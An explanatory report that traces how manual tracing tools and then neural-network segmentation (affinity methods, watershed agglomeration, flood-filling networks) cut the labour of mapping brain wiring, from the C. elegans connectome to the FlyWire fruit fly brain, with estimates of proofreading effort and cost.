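# How much machine learning sped up the mapping of brain wiring, from the fly to the mouse

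## How a brain is mapped, and what a speedup means

Connectomics is the branch of neuroscience that maps nervous systems cell by cell. A connectome is a map of all the neurons in a piece of nervous system and the synapses between them. A neuron is a cell that carries electrical signals. Its branches, called neurites, are typically of two kinds. Dendrites mostly receive signals, and the axon, which is usually longer and thinner, sends them. A synapse is the junction where one neuron passes a signal to another, and a single neuron may have thousands.

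In 1986, Sydney Brenner, John White and colleagues published the first connectome, that of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. The team did everything by hand because the computers of the time could not cope with the images, according to *The Mind of a Mouse*, by Abbott, Bock and colleagues. Nearly forty years later, Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues (2024) published a map of a whole fruit fly brain, with 139,255 neurons, in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*. In their project, FlyWire, software traced the neurons and people then corrected the result. Machine learning explains part of the growth between the two maps, and faster microscopes, better tools for human tracers and organised volunteers explain some of the rest.

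### From tissue to wiring diagram

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) divides brain mapping into five stages. Dividing it into nine steps separates those that machine learning has changed from those it has not.

Technicians first fix the brain by perfusing it with chemicals that hold its structure in place. They then remove it and stain it with heavy metals, usually osmium, which make the cell membranes stand out under an electron beam. The stain has to reach the middle of the tissue evenly, and Abbott and colleagues listed uniform staining of nearly a cubic centimetre among the hurdles to mapping a mouse brain. By 2024, improved recipes could penetrate a whole mouse brain, according to *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (Collins, Huffman and Koene, 2024).

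Next, a diamond knife cuts the block into sections, typically 30 to 100 nanometres thick. Alternatively, an ion beam mills 5 to 20 nanometres at a time off the face of the block, and a microscope photographs each fresh surface. Collins and colleagues describe an automated cutter that collects more than 4,000 sections a day, each about a square millimetre in area. At that rate, 0.16 cubic millimetres of tissue a day, one such machine would need more than eight years to cut a mouse brain. A lost or folded section leaves a gap in every neurite that crosses it.

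The next step is imaging. The thinnest axons are about 50 nanometres wide and the cleft at a synapse is 20 to 30, according to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues). Researchers therefore ask for voxels (3D pixels) of roughly 10 to 20 nanometres. The voxels for one cubic millimetre of human cortex measured 4 by 4 by 33 nanometres, which comes to about 1.9 quadrillion voxels.

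Software then aligns the images into a continuous stack. Poor alignment creates more work later. Zanichelli and colleagues call it a dominant cause of errors in automatic tracing.

Segmentation assigns each voxel to the neuron it belongs to. Neural networks now do this, after training on examples that people have labelled. The first pass usually avoids doubtful joins, because a wrong join is harder to repair than a missing one, so it leaves each neuron in many fragments. Agglomeration then joins the fragments into larger pieces.

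Synapse detection finds the junctions and decides which neuron sends and which receives. The visible signs of a synapse are a cluster of small vesicles on the sending side, a narrow cleft, and a dark thickening on the facing membranes (Turegano-Lopez, de las Pozas and colleagues, 2024, *Tracing nerve fibers with volume electron microscopy to quantitatively analyze brain connectivity*). In the fly, one sending site usually serves several receivers. Dorkenwald and colleagues count each sender–receiver pair as a synapse, which gives about 130 million for the whole brain.

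In proofreading, people correct the software's errors. The last step, cell typing, groups the finished neurons by shape and connections. The fly brain has more than 8,400 types.

Proofreading accounts for most of the cost of any large map. Payne (2024), in *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains*, estimates its share at more than 95% for a mouse brain. Payne's cost breakdown, adapted from a Wellcome Trust report, allots $300 million to imaging, $800 million to alignment and segmentation, and between $7 billion and $21 billion to proofreading, which puts proofreading at 86% to 95% of the total. Either way, most of what machine learning could save is the time people spend correcting errors.

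### Split and merge errors

Automatic segmentation makes two kinds of error. The first, a split error, breaks one neuron into two or more pieces. Suppose an axon makes 100 synapses, and halfway along it narrows where a fold has damaged a few sections. The software stops at the fold and starts a new object on the far side. The map then correctly assigns 50 synapses to the neuron but leaves the other 50 on an unidentified fragment.

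A merge error joins two neurons into one. Suppose the axons of neurons A and B run side by side, and a patch of weak stain hides the membrane between them. The software fills both as a single object with two cell bodies. A's inputs now appear to drive B's targets, and B's inputs appear to drive A's. This one mistake makes the wiring of both cells wrong, and a merge with a third neuron would spoil that one too. The error rate, measured as splits and merges per millimetre of neurite, largely determines how many hours of proofreading a map needs.

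Even a finished map has many splits. In FlyWire's published version, 93.7% of the sending sides of synapses belong to a proofread neuron, but only 44.7% of the receiving sides do. Most receiving sides are on thin twigs, and the proofreaders reattached relatively few of those.

### How big the brains are

The fly brain has 139,255 neurons, the mouse brain about 70 million and the human brain about 80 billion. About 52 million of the mouse's neurons are in the cerebellum and fewer than 9 million are in the neocortex. Collins and colleagues use a volume of 500 cubic millimetres for the mouse brain and 1.2 million for the human brain. Abbott and colleagues put the increase in volume from worm to mouse at ten million-fold, which makes the worm's nervous tissue about 0.00005 cubic millimetres.

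Neuron counts do not rise in proportion to volume. *Of mice and men* reports about 137,600 neurons per cubic millimetre in the mouse temporal cortex and 25,700, about a fifth as many, in the human temporal cortex.

Turegano-Lopez and colleagues traced every fibre in three samples from mouse cortex and hippocampus and found 7.5 to 9.4 kilometres of fibre per cubic millimetre. Dendrites made up 0.6 to 1.0 kilometres of this. Nearly all the rest was axon, counting as axon the thin fibres that crossed a sample without making a synapse. Each sample was less than a millionth of a cubic millimetre, and the team chose spots free of cell bodies and blood vessels. A reasonable round figure for cortex is 7 kilometres of axon and 1 kilometre of dendrite per cubic millimetre.

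Published ratios of mouse to fly brain size differ more than fiftyfold. The mouse brain has about 500 times as many neurons as the fly's. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that its volume is about 5,000 times as large, Payne estimates about 6,500 times, and Collins and colleagues estimate 28,571 times. Collins and colleagues divide the volume of the whole mouse brain, 500 cubic millimetres, by 0.0175 cubic millimetres. Dorkenwald and colleagues give that smaller figure as the volume of the fly's neuropil alone, the synapse-rich interior without the surrounding layer of cell bodies. Zanichelli and colleagues give a range of 0.04 to 0.08 cubic millimetres for the whole fly brain, and the upper end fits Payne's ratio.

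The ratio of 28,571 compares mismatched volumes, but it happens to be close to the ratio of wiring lengths. FlyWire's neurons have a combined length of 149 metres in 0.0175 cubic millimetres, or 8.5 kilometres per cubic millimetre, which is almost the density of mouse cortex. If the whole mouse brain were as densely wired as its cortex, it would hold about 4,000 kilometres of neurite, some 27,000 times the fly's. That ratio is probably too high, since cell bodies and blood vessels take up part of the mouse brain and the 149 metres omit the fly's unattached twigs.

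| | Worm | Fly | Mouse | Human | Mouse ÷ fly | Costs that scale with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 302 | 139,255 | 70 million | 80 billion | 500 | Cell typing |
| Brain volume (mm³) | 0.00005 | 0.08 | 500 | 1.2 million | 6,000 | Imaging, storage, alignment, segmentation |
| Neurite length (km) | – | 0.15 | up to 4,000 | – | up to 27,000 | Proofreading |

Forecasts depend heavily on the choice of ratio. Dorkenwald and colleagues estimate that FlyWire took 33 person-years of proofreading. Scaling that up to the mouse gives about 17,000 person-years by neuron count, 200,000 by volume, and 900,000 by length of wiring. Published forecasts also vary widely. Wellcome's roadmap, *Scaling up connectomics*, gives about 100,000 person-years with present technology, while *NeuroAI for AI Safety* attributes a figure of 300,000 to 1 million to the same roadmap.

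### Four meanings of "speedup"

A claim that mapping has become faster can refer to any of four quantities. Labour per neuron is the number of hours people spend on one finished cell. Labour per millimetre divides those hours by the length of neurite instead. Money per neuron brings in wages, microscopes and computing. Calendar time is how long the project lasts from tissue to map. An invented pair of projects, with wages as the only expense, shows how far apart they can be:

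- By hand, ten people trace 1,000 neurons with 1 mm of neurite each, at 10 hours per neuron and $50 an hour: 10,000 hours, $500,000, six months.
- With automatic segmentation, two people correct 1,000 neurons with 50 mm each, at 5 hours per neuron and $10 an hour: 5,000 hours, $50,000, fifteen months.
- The speedup is 2-fold in labour per neuron, 100-fold in labour per millimetre and 10-fold in money per neuron, yet the project takes two and a half times as long.

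Real figures can mislead in the same way. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an average of 11.2 hours per neuron for early tracing by hand, and about 40 hours to proofread the local axon of one pyramidal neuron, a common large cell of the mouse cortex, after software has segmented it. The second figure is almost four times the first because mammalian neurons are larger than a fly's and have more complicated shapes, not because automation slowed the work.

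Cost per neuron has fallen most sharply, from an estimated $16,500 for the worm to about $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish, adjusted for inflation. These are best estimates for the whole process from tissue preparation onwards, so the 165-fold drop includes cheaper imaging as well as better algorithms. The cost also depends on wages, since forty hours of proofreading cost $400 at the outsourced rate of $10 an hour but would cost $2,000 at $50 with the same software.

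Calendar time depends on how many people and machines a project can pay for. Mapping the worm took fifteen years. For the mouse, Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* reports a Wellcome estimate that imaging alone would occupy 20 electron microscopes for about five years. On that plan, the project would take at least that long even if an algorithm eliminated all proofreading.

### The manual baseline

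Every speedup is a ratio whose numerator is the manual baseline, the labour a map would have taken if people had traced every neuron by hand. For large maps the baseline is an estimate, because nobody traces a whole fly brain by hand just to measure how long it takes.

Schlegel, Costa and Jefferis estimated that mapping the adult fly brain by hand would take roughly 500 to 5,000 person-years. FlyWire needed 33, a 15-fold to 150-fold speedup. Multiplying 139,255 neurons by 11.2 hours each gives another estimate of about 780 person-years (at 2,000 hours a year), or a 24-fold speedup. This assumes that the neurons in the timed sample were of typical size, but size varies by region. Neurons in the fly's central brain average 2.13 millimetres of neurite, while the far more numerous neurons in the optic lobes average only 0.69 millimetres.

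Tracing speed depends as much on the tool as on the animal. Neuroscience News' *Ten Fold Speed Up For the Reconstruction of Neural Networks* describes webKnossos, an online program for following neurites through image stacks. With it, trained annotators traced 1.5 millimetres of axon or 2.1 of dendrite per hour in mammalian cortex, 4 to 13 times the pace of earlier tools. FlyWire took 33 person-years to cover 149 metres, or 2.3 millimetres per hour. Compared with webKnossos, automatic segmentation gave the fly project almost no speedup.

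That comparison is unfair to FlyWire. The tissue is different, and the annotators' pace is for drawing lines along neurites, whereas FlyWire's hours went into whole cells. A sample of those cells barely changed after another round of proofreading. A sound baseline needs the same tissue, the same standard of accuracy and the best manual tool of its day. Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet draw a precise historical trendline, because published methods differ in computing power, image quality and the kind of neuron they target. They would like projects to report hours of labour per cubic micrometre.

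The uncertainty is just as large in cortex. At webKnossos speeds, one pass through the 7 kilometres of axon and 1 kilometre of dendrite in a cubic millimetre would take about 5 million hours, or 2,600 person-years. With the earlier tools it would take 10,000 to 33,000 person-years. Neuroscience News' *Speeding Up Reconstruction of the Connectome* quotes up to 500,000 hours for manual analysis of a piece of cortex, enough time at webKnossos speeds to cover about a tenth of a cubic millimetre. The speedup of a new algorithm over the older tools therefore includes a 4- to 13-fold gain that came from a better interface rather than from machine learning.

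## 1970s to 2014: tracing by hand sets the baseline

### The worm map on paper

Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist in Cambridge, England, chose *C. elegans* in the 1960s because he wanted an animal whose nervous system he could describe completely, synapse by synapse. *The beginning of connectomics* (Emmons, 2015) describes the work. Nichol Thomson, an electron microscopist, cut worms into long unbroken series of thin sections and photographed them. In 1969 Brenner hired John White, a new physics graduate who had taught himself electronics, to take over the tracing, which Brenner hoped to do by computer.

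The laboratory bought a Modular I, a room-sized machine with 64 kilobytes of memory and 22 megabytes of disk space, and had to write an operating system for it before starting on the tracing program. The group transferred the aligned micrographs to a filmstrip and projected the frames one by one onto a digitising tablet, where a person traced the outline of every cell. The computer then stacked the outlines into a three-dimensional model. The system ran, and White described it in a doctoral thesis, but it was not powerful enough to map even a worm's nervous system. Most of the labour would have remained even with a bigger computer, because a person still had to draw each outline.

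So the group went back to paper. Eileen Southgate, a technician, printed the micrographs on 12-by-16-inch glossy sheets. She and White marked the neurites with fine drafting pens, giving each neuron its own coloured number and following it from sheet to sheet. Sometimes two tracks met at a branch point and turned out to be one neuron, so Southgate and White had to remove one set of numbers with alcohol and rewrite it in the other colour. They ended up with a line drawing of each neuron with its synapses marked along it, rather than its full three-dimensional shape. Together, the drawings recorded about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 junctions with muscle and 600 gap junctions, which are direct electrical links between cells. The Royal Society received the manuscript in August 1984, fifteen years after White began, but publication had to wait until 1986 for the funds and space to print its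 450 pages.

The map combines several worms. None of Thomson's series covered the whole nervous system, so the team joined overlapping series from different animals, whose neurons looked enough alike to match. Zanichelli and colleagues list three adult hermaphrodites, one larva and one adult male. *The Structure of the Nervous System of the Nematode Caenorhabditis elegans*, the 1986 paper, omits the pharynx, the worm's feeding organ, which Albertson and Thomson had described ten years earlier, and leaves a large gap in the nerve cord that runs along the belly. In *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (2009), Varshney and colleagues used new micrographs to fill most of that gap. They wrote that previous attempts to complete the diagram had assumed, without good grounds, that a few traced neurons were typical of others. People later judged software against hand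 tracing, even though hand tracing had omissions.

The later estimate of $16,500 per neuron, in 2025 dollars, comes to about $5 million for 302 neurons, or $330,000 a year for fifteen years. That is a plausible budget for a microscope and a few staff. It is probably too high as a baseline, because it includes the cost of doing the work for the first time. *Learning from connectomics on the fly* (Schlegel, Costa and Jefferis, 2017) said that another worm connectome would by then take weeks instead of years. Any fall in cost measured from 1986 therefore includes gains from decades of practice and better manual tools.

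### From outlines to skeletons

According to Emmons, twenty-six years passed before more powerful computers made another study of this kind possible. In the meantime, engineers automated much of the cutting and imaging, and the backlog of untraced tissue grew quickly.

One way to trace a neurite was contouring, in which a person draws its outline in every slice. This took 200 to 400 hours per millimetre of neurite. A cube of retina a tenth of a millimetre on each side (a thousandth of a cubic millimetre) contains at least 300 millimetres of neurite, so contouring all of it would take about 60,000 hours, or 30 person-years.

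In 2011 a group at the Max Planck Institute for Medical Research in Heidelberg introduced KNOSSOS, a program for tracing skeletons instead. The tracer starts at a given point, usually the cell body, clicks to place a marker in the middle of the neurite, then moves seven to ten slices along and clicks again. The program joins the two markers with a line. At a fork, the tracer flags the spot and follows one branch to its end, and the program then returns the tracer to the flag to follow the other branch. Three perpendicular views of the tissue help the tracer follow neurites that run at an angle to the slices.

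Skeleton tracing took an average of 5.9 hours per millimetre, about 50 times as fast as contouring, with a range of 20 to 130. The gain came from having people draw less, without any machine learning. But a skeleton omits the neurite's surface, so it cannot show where two neurites touch. KNOSSOS ran on an ordinary laptop, which let the group employ more than 80 undergraduates after 10 to 40 hours of training each.

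### How often a tracer goes wrong

Even experts make mistakes when tracing neurons by hand. Two experienced neuroscientists independently traced the same amacrine cell, a type of neuron in the retina, with 0.8 millimetres of branches. Their skeletons disagreed in twelve places. In ten of these, one of them had missed a branch through inattention. The images there were clear enough that the two quickly agreed once they looked again. A missed branch is a split error, and one near the base of a large branch can leave thousands of synapses out of the map.

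The Heidelberg group's remedy was to have several people trace the same neurite and let a computer combine the results. For every line between two markers, the computer counts how many tracers reached that spot (*N*) and how many of them carried on past it (*T*). It treats each decision as the toss of a biased coin. If *p* is the chance that a tracer will follow the neurite at that spot, the probability of seeing *T* votes out of *N* is

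P(*T* | *N*, *p*) = C(*N*, *T*) · *p*^*T* · (1 − *p*)^(*N* − *T*),

where C(*N*, *T*) is the number of ways to choose *T* tracers from *N*. The value of *p* differs from spot to spot, and nobody can observe it directly. The computer first estimates how common each value is across the whole set of tracings. It then works out, for each line, whether *p* is more likely to lie above one half or below it, and deletes the line in the second case.

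The resulting rule is more lenient than a majority vote. In one worked example with four tracers, two votes are enough to keep a line, but one is not. The rule is lenient because most continuations are obvious, with *p* close to 1, so a disagreement often means that somebody overlooked something. The method also assumes that a large enough crowd would converge on the truth, so if a bad patch of stain misleads most people in the same way, extra votes only make the wrong answer look more certain.

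Fifty people then traced one amacrine cell with about 0.6 millimetres of neurite. The researchers compared the consensus of smaller sets of tracers with the consensus of all fifty. The hours in the table below are the number of tracers multiplied by 5.9.

| Tracers per neurite | Hours per mm | Average distance between errors (µm) | Errors per mm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 39 | 26 |
| 5 | 30 | 83 | 12 |
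| 10 | 59 | 281 | 3.6 |
| 25 | 148 | 600 | 1.7 |

A single tracer made an error every 39 micrometres. Using 25 tracers cut errors to about a fifteenth but took 25 times the labour. Even so, tracing 25 skeletons took less time than drawing the outlines once. The error rates for larger sets of tracers are somewhat too low, because those tracers were among the fifty people who supplied the reference answer.

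Tracing everything 25 times is wasteful, because all the tracers agreed at 68% of locations. The group therefore simulated a scheme in which people retrace only the disputed spots. They estimated the work needed to get down to one error in a rod bipolar cell, a small retinal neuron with about 0.37 millimetres of neurite. It would take 18 or 19 tracings if the whole cell were retraced each time, but an average of four with the targeted scheme.

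On that basis, the group estimated that tracing skeletons of all the bipolar and ganglion cells in a small block of retina, about 300 millimetres of neurite, would take 7,500 hours. A team of 120 students working part-time could finish in three months. The estimate works out to 0.04 millimetres per hour of work, a quarter of the speed of one tracer making a single pass. A manual baseline that counts only one pass therefore understates the labour needed for an accurate map and makes the speedup from automation look smaller than it was.

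### Flight mode

The next large gain came from changing what the tracer sees. In 2017, a team under Moritz Helmstaedter at the Max Planck Institute for Brain Research in Frankfurt released webKnossos, the online program annotators used to trace 1.5 millimetres of axon per hour. Its "flight mode" replaces the several views of earlier programs with one centred on the tracer's position inside the neurite, and the tracer steers along the axon like a pilot. The team and scalable minds, a software company, spent five years developing the tool, including ways to predict the flight path and send image data to the browser fast enough to keep up with the tracer, according to Neuroscience News.

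Flight mode is about nine times as fast as the skeleton tracing of 2011, and 300 to 600 times as fast as contouring. These ratios are rough, because the earlier measurements come from retina and the later ones from cortex. Still, improving what people drew and how the images were displayed had made tracing by hand more than 100 times as fast, without any software to recognise the neurons.

FlyWire's 2.3 millimetres per hour was hardly better than a single pass in flight mode. But if an accurate map needs an average of four tracings, as the simulation for retina suggested, flight mode drops to between 0.4 and 0.5 millimetres per hour, and FlyWire is four to six times as fast. The size of this correction is a guess, because nobody has shown that four is the right number for cortex or for the fly.

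Helmstaedter's team thought 1.5 millimetres per hour was about the fastest a person could follow an axon in such images. If so, further large savings in time had to come from giving people less to trace, and the team said it was returning to the automated part of the analysis.

### The larval fly: a map made largely by hand

The brain of the fruit fly larva is the closest thing to a control group for automated mapping. It has about 3,000 neurons, and people traced most of them by hand while neural networks were becoming useful for segmentation. *The connectome of an insect brain*, which Winding and colleagues published in 2023, explains that they chose the newly hatched larva because it behaves in varied ways, yet its brain is compact enough to image and reconstruct in a reasonable time. Until then, researchers had complete maps of only three organisms, with at most several hundred brain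 neurons each.

Work on the larva began in 2012 under Albert Cardona at the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia. By 2017 it involved more than 15 laboratories and 50 researchers, according to Schlegel and colleagues. The laboratories shared one set of images of the whole central nervous system and traced it in CATMAID, a web program for collaborative skeleton tracing. Each laboratory worked on the circuits it wanted to study, such as those for smell, learning or movement, and published results along the way. The full brain map appeared eleven years after the work began.

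Two rough calculations give an idea of the labour:

- At the 11.2 hours per neuron that Zanichelli and colleagues cite for early hand tracing, 3,000 neurons would take 34,000 hours, or 17 person-years.
- Schlegel and colleagues put the adult fly's brain at 45 times the larva's volume and its wiring at about 100 metres. The larva would then have 2.2 metres, which at their tracing speed of 0.1 millimetres per hour takes 22,000 hours, or 11 person-years.

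The second calculation covers the larva's whole central nervous system, not just the brain. Both calculations omit planning and analysis, which Schlegel and colleagues thought would at least double the time. A total of 10 to 35 person-years therefore seems reasonable for the larval brain. FlyWire spent 33 person-years proofreading a brain with 46 times as many neurons.

Calendar time gives a weaker comparison. The adult map came out in 2024, a year after the larval map and seven years after the adult images became public. The larval laboratories chose which neurons to trace based on what they wanted to learn about behaviour, so a team aiming only to complete the map could probably have finished sooner.

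### The estimate of 500 to 5,000 person-years

Schlegel and colleagues based their estimate for the adult fly on their own experience tracing neurons in the first complete set of electron microscope images of an adult fly brain, which Davi Bock's group at Janelia had taken over about 16 months. In four person-years, they had traced 0.7 metres of neurite, or roughly 0.1 millimetres per hour. From data on the larva, they assumed at least 10 kilometres of neurite per cubic millimetre and estimated that the adult brain contains about 100 metres. At their tracing speed, that would take a million hours, or 500 person-years.

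The top of the range is less well supported. The paper's abstract gives 500 to 5,000 person-years, while its main text gives 500 to 2,000, at a cost of $50 million to $200 million. Doubling the 500 to allow for planning and analysis would give 1,000. The paper contains no calculation for the 5,000 figure, so a speedup based on it deserves little weight.

The lower figure is better supported, because FlyWire later mapped the same images. The neurons it mapped have 149 metres of neurite, 50% more than the estimate. At the 2017 pace of 0.7 metres per four person-years, tracing them by hand would have taken about 850 person-years. FlyWire took 33, a 26-fold reduction. This is the fairest comparison available for the adult fly, since the tissue and the images are the same.

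This estimate of the saving still has weaknesses. It may be too high, because the hand tracers were researchers pursuing particular neurons and may have followed the fine twigs further than FlyWire's proofreaders did. A display like flight mode might also have sped up the hand tracing. But the 2017 pace leaves out the time for repeating the work to catch mistakes, which lowers the estimate.

Schlegel and colleagues thought that labour had to fall by a factor of 10 to 100 before mapping a whole adult brain became practical. They reasoned that if correcting a mistake takes as long as making a tracing decision by hand, a 100-fold saving requires software that is right more than 99% of the time. People would also need a way to avoid checking all the correct results, since even quick checks add up over a whole brain. The group expected a complete adult connectome within five years, probably from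 a slower kind of microscopy with thinner slices, because the automated methods of 2017 needed such images to beat human tracers. It took seven years, and software improved enough to work with the thicker slices Bock's group already had.

Tracing a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex at the fly tracers' speed would take about 22,000 person-years, assuming it contains 4.6 kilometres of neurite.

### The view in 2014

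A 2014 cost analysis considered three ways to map the connectome of a whole mouse brain. The first was to image the brain with electron microscopy and trace axons through the images. The study concluded that imaging could cost less than $100 million, because microscopes with many parallel beams were on the way. Image analysis was the limit, and the study gave no firm total for it because better algorithms or large-scale crowdsourcing might make it far cheaper.

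They were right that image analysis would be the limit. In Wellcome's cost estimate, proofreading a mouse brain is at least 23 times as expensive as imaging it. They were also right about the two possible remedies, as FlyWire used both better algorithms and a large community of proofreaders. In 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues judged that the newest algorithms reduce the cost of proofreading a cubic millimetre to about that of imaging it. If that holds for a whole brain, image analysis will no longer be the clear limit.

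The imaging forecast looks two to three times too low, since Wellcome puts the cost at $200 million to $300 million, according to Asimov Press. Nobody has yet tested either figure on a whole mouse brain. Schons (2025) reports in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* that, as of 2025, the largest sample of rodent brain imaged at this resolution was about one cubic millimetre. Schons also mentions a project whose refurbished electron microscopes achieved similar speeds to new ones at a tenth of the price. Imaging a whole mouse brain could therefore still turn out to cost less than $100 million, but nobody could have done it at that price in 2014.

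The other two routes were meant to avoid tracing axons, and the analysts were too hopeful about how soon such cheap methods would mature. One route was to identify the two cells that meet at each synapse by reading combinations of molecular labels there with a light microscope. The analysts thought this might map a mouse brain for less than $10 million. Ten years later, *NeuroAI for AI Safety* gave a similar estimate of $7 million per brain, after $10 million for equipment, for a related method that labels whole neurons with protein barcodes. That estimate depends on the barcodes eliminating proofreading, which they had not yet done at scale.

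The cheapest route would use no images. Neurons would exchange DNA or RNA barcodes across their synapses, and a sequencing machine would read the pairs, at a cost of $100,000 to $1 million per mouse brain. The analysts thought a map of the mouse cortex might eventually cost $1,000 if sequencing prices fell further. In 2024 sequencing was still an emerging method, and nearly all the synapse-level maps completed by 2025 came from electron microscopes.

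## 2007 to 2019: neural networks learn to trace neurons

Researchers had wanted software that could trace neurons since the 1960s and 1970s, according to *Convolutional nets for reconstructing neural circuits from brain images* (Lee, Turner and colleagues, 2019). Neural networks made their first clear progress in 2007, when Jain and colleagues trained a convolutional network that found the edges of neurons better than conventional image-processing programs. A convolutional network applies the same small filters to every part of an image and learns the filters' weights from examples that people have labelled. The 2007 network had 34,041 weights, while the one used in *A Deep Structured Learning Approach Towards Automating Connectome Reconstruction* (Funke, Tschopp and colleagues, 2017) had 84 million.

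Two methods came to dominate. Affinity methods locate the boundaries between neurons, then assemble each neuron from the pieces between those boundaries. Flood-filling networks trace one neuron at a time, extending outward from a starting point.

### Scoring the boundaries

The edge of a neuron is hard to find automatically. Neurons are full of internal membranes, around mitochondria and other structures, which the network has to ignore, and the outer membrane is faint wherever it stained poorly. When sections are thick, an axon that runs at a slant can also shift sideways by more than its own width from one section to the next. If the network must label every voxel as either "inside" or "boundary", some voxels then have no right answer, because "inside" joins the axon to a different cell in the next section and "boundary" cuts the axon in two.

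In 2010 Turaga and colleagues proposed scoring the links between voxels instead of the voxels themselves. For each pair of neighbouring voxels, the network outputs an affinity, a number from 0 to 1 that estimates how likely the two are to belong to the same neuron. A voxel can have a high affinity with its neighbours in the same section and a low one with the voxel above it. Most networks that predict affinities are U-Nets, which shrink the image in stages to capture large structures and then enlarge it again while adding back the fine detail. This lets the same network handle both thick dendrites and thin axons.

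In a hypothetical row of eight voxels, voxels 1 to 4 belong to neuron A and voxels 5 to 8 belong to neuron B. A dark speck inside B weakens the link between voxels 6 and 7.

| Link between voxels | 1–2 | 2–3 | 3–4 | 4–5 | 5–6 | 6–7 | 7–8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the link lies | in A | in A | in A | A to B | in B | in B | in B |
| Affinity, clear membrane | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.10 | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.94 |
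| Affinity, faded membrane | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.94 |

The simplest method is to choose a threshold and cut every link below it. When the membrane is clear, any threshold between 0.10 and 0.55 separates A from B and leaves both whole. When the membrane has faded, no threshold does both. A threshold of 0.5 puts all eight voxels in one object, which is a merge error. A threshold of 0.7 separates A from B but also splits B in two at the speck.

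Two neurons are easier to join by mistake in real tissue than in the row, because they touch across a whole sheet of membrane. One bad link anywhere in that sheet joins them, even if the rest of the membrane is clear.

### From fragments to neurons

Affinity methods therefore begin by splitting the image into too many pieces. The watershed algorithm treats the scores as a landscape in which the insides of neurites are valleys and the membranes are ridges. It floods each valley from its lowest point and draws a border wherever two floods meet. This splits the row with the faded membrane into three fragments: voxels 1 to 4, 5 to 6, and 7 to 8.

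Agglomeration then joins the fragments, starting with the pair that has the best score. A common score is the mean affinity over all the links between two fragments. Suppose each pair of neighbouring fragments in the example touches across ten links. Between A and the first piece of B, nine links have an affinity of 0.10 and one has 0.60, so the mean is 0.15. Between the two pieces of B, nine links have 0.90 and one has 0.55, so the mean is 0.865. A threshold of 0.5 now correctly joins the pieces of B and leaves A separate.

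Averaging fails when the stain has faded across the whole contact. If all ten links score 0.60, the mean is also 0.60, and A and B merge. Averaging also helps little where two thin axons touch at only one or two voxels, because there are few other links to offset a bad score. Funke and colleagues used a percentile of the scores instead of the mean, for much the same purpose. By sorting the scores into 256 bins, they kept the computing time proportional to the size of the volume, at about 2.6 seconds per million voxels. At that speed, one machine would need about 157 years to process the 1.9 quadrillion voxels in a cubic millimetre of human cortex, and 1,000 machines would need about two months.

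### Training against merges

Funke and colleagues also changed what the network learns to avoid. Their training method starts from the fact that a chain of voxels is only as strong as its weakest link. For any two voxels *u* and *v*, the highest threshold at which they stay joined is

M(*u*, *v*) = max over all paths from *u* to *v* of (the lowest affinity on the path).

The training penalty is the sum, over every pair of voxels, of (*t* − M)², where *t* is 1 if the two voxels belong to the same neuron and 0 otherwise. In the row with the faded membrane, if the penalty were calculated for each link separately, the mistake between voxels 4 and 5 would add 0.60², or 0.36. But that link wrongly connects each of A's four voxels with each of B's four. Funke and colleagues set all the affinities inside each neuron to 1 for this part of the calculation, so the mistake counts 16 times and adds 5.76.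 In a real volume, a hole one voxel wide between two neurons of a million voxels each would count a trillion times.

On a test volume of mouse cortex, a U-Net trained this way made one merge error every 21 micrometres, compared with one every 1.7 micrometres for a U-Net trained without the new penalty. The rate of split errors hardly changed. The better network still made an error of one kind or the other every 4.8 micrometres, or about 207 per millimetre.

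### Growing one neuron at a time

Januszewski, Maitin-Shepard and colleagues (2016), in *Flood-Filling Networks*, replaced the separate steps of boundary-finding and grouping with a single network, which works as follows:

1. The software places a seed at a point that probably lies well inside a neurite.
2. The network receives a small window of the image around the seed. It also receives a mask of the same size, which records how likely each voxel is to belong to the current neuron. At the start, only the seed has a high value.
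3. The network outputs an improved mask for the window.
4. Wherever the mask is high near the edge of the window, the window moves in that direction. The network runs again, with its own earlier output as part of the input.
5. When the window has nowhere left to go, the neuron is finished. The software sets its voxels aside and starts again from a new seed.

The mask marks the object the network is following. Where a membrane has faded, the shape of the neurite traced so far can indicate where its edge should be. But if the fill leaks into a neighbouring neurite, it can continue along it for a long way.

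The full system, which Januszewski and colleagues published in 2018, guards against leaks by segmenting the tissue several times, with different seeds and at different resolutions. It keeps two voxels together only if every run put them in the same object. This removes many merges but leaves more splits. The system then repairs some of these splits by starting a fill in one fragment and checking whether it spreads into the next.

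Flood-filling needs far more computing than affinity methods. In a common configuration, the window measures 33 by 33 by 17 voxels and moves in steps of 8, 8 and 4, so the network can process a voxel in the middle of a large neurite about 70 times. It processes many of the same voxels again when it fills neighbouring neurites. An affinity network needs only one pass over the whole volume, with some overlap between blocks. Sheridan, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Local shape descriptors for neuron segmentation*, found that affinity methods needed about a hundredth of the computation. They estimated that a flood-filling network running on 1,000 graphics processors would take 226 years to segment a whole mouse brain. A hundredfold saving would reduce that to a little over two years. Processing large structures at lower resolution makes flood-filling about five times as fast, but it is still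 slower than affinity methods.

Sheridan and colleagues also compared the errors, using brain tissue from a zebra finch, a songbird. During training, their affinity network also had to predict the size, centre and direction of the piece of neuron around each voxel, which forced it to use more of the surrounding image. They compared its output with that of a flood-filling network using the variation of information, an error measure that adds a term for splits to a term for merges, so lower scores are better.

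| | Splits | Merges | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affinity network | 0.80 | 1.44 | 2.24 |
| Flood-filling network | 1.14 | 1.12 | 2.26 |

The totals are almost equal, but the affinity network merged more and the flood-filling network split more. If merges take longer to repair than splits, a project with plenty of computing time and few proofreaders might prefer flood-filling. Sheridan and colleagues note that newer proofreading tools make that difference in repair time less certain.

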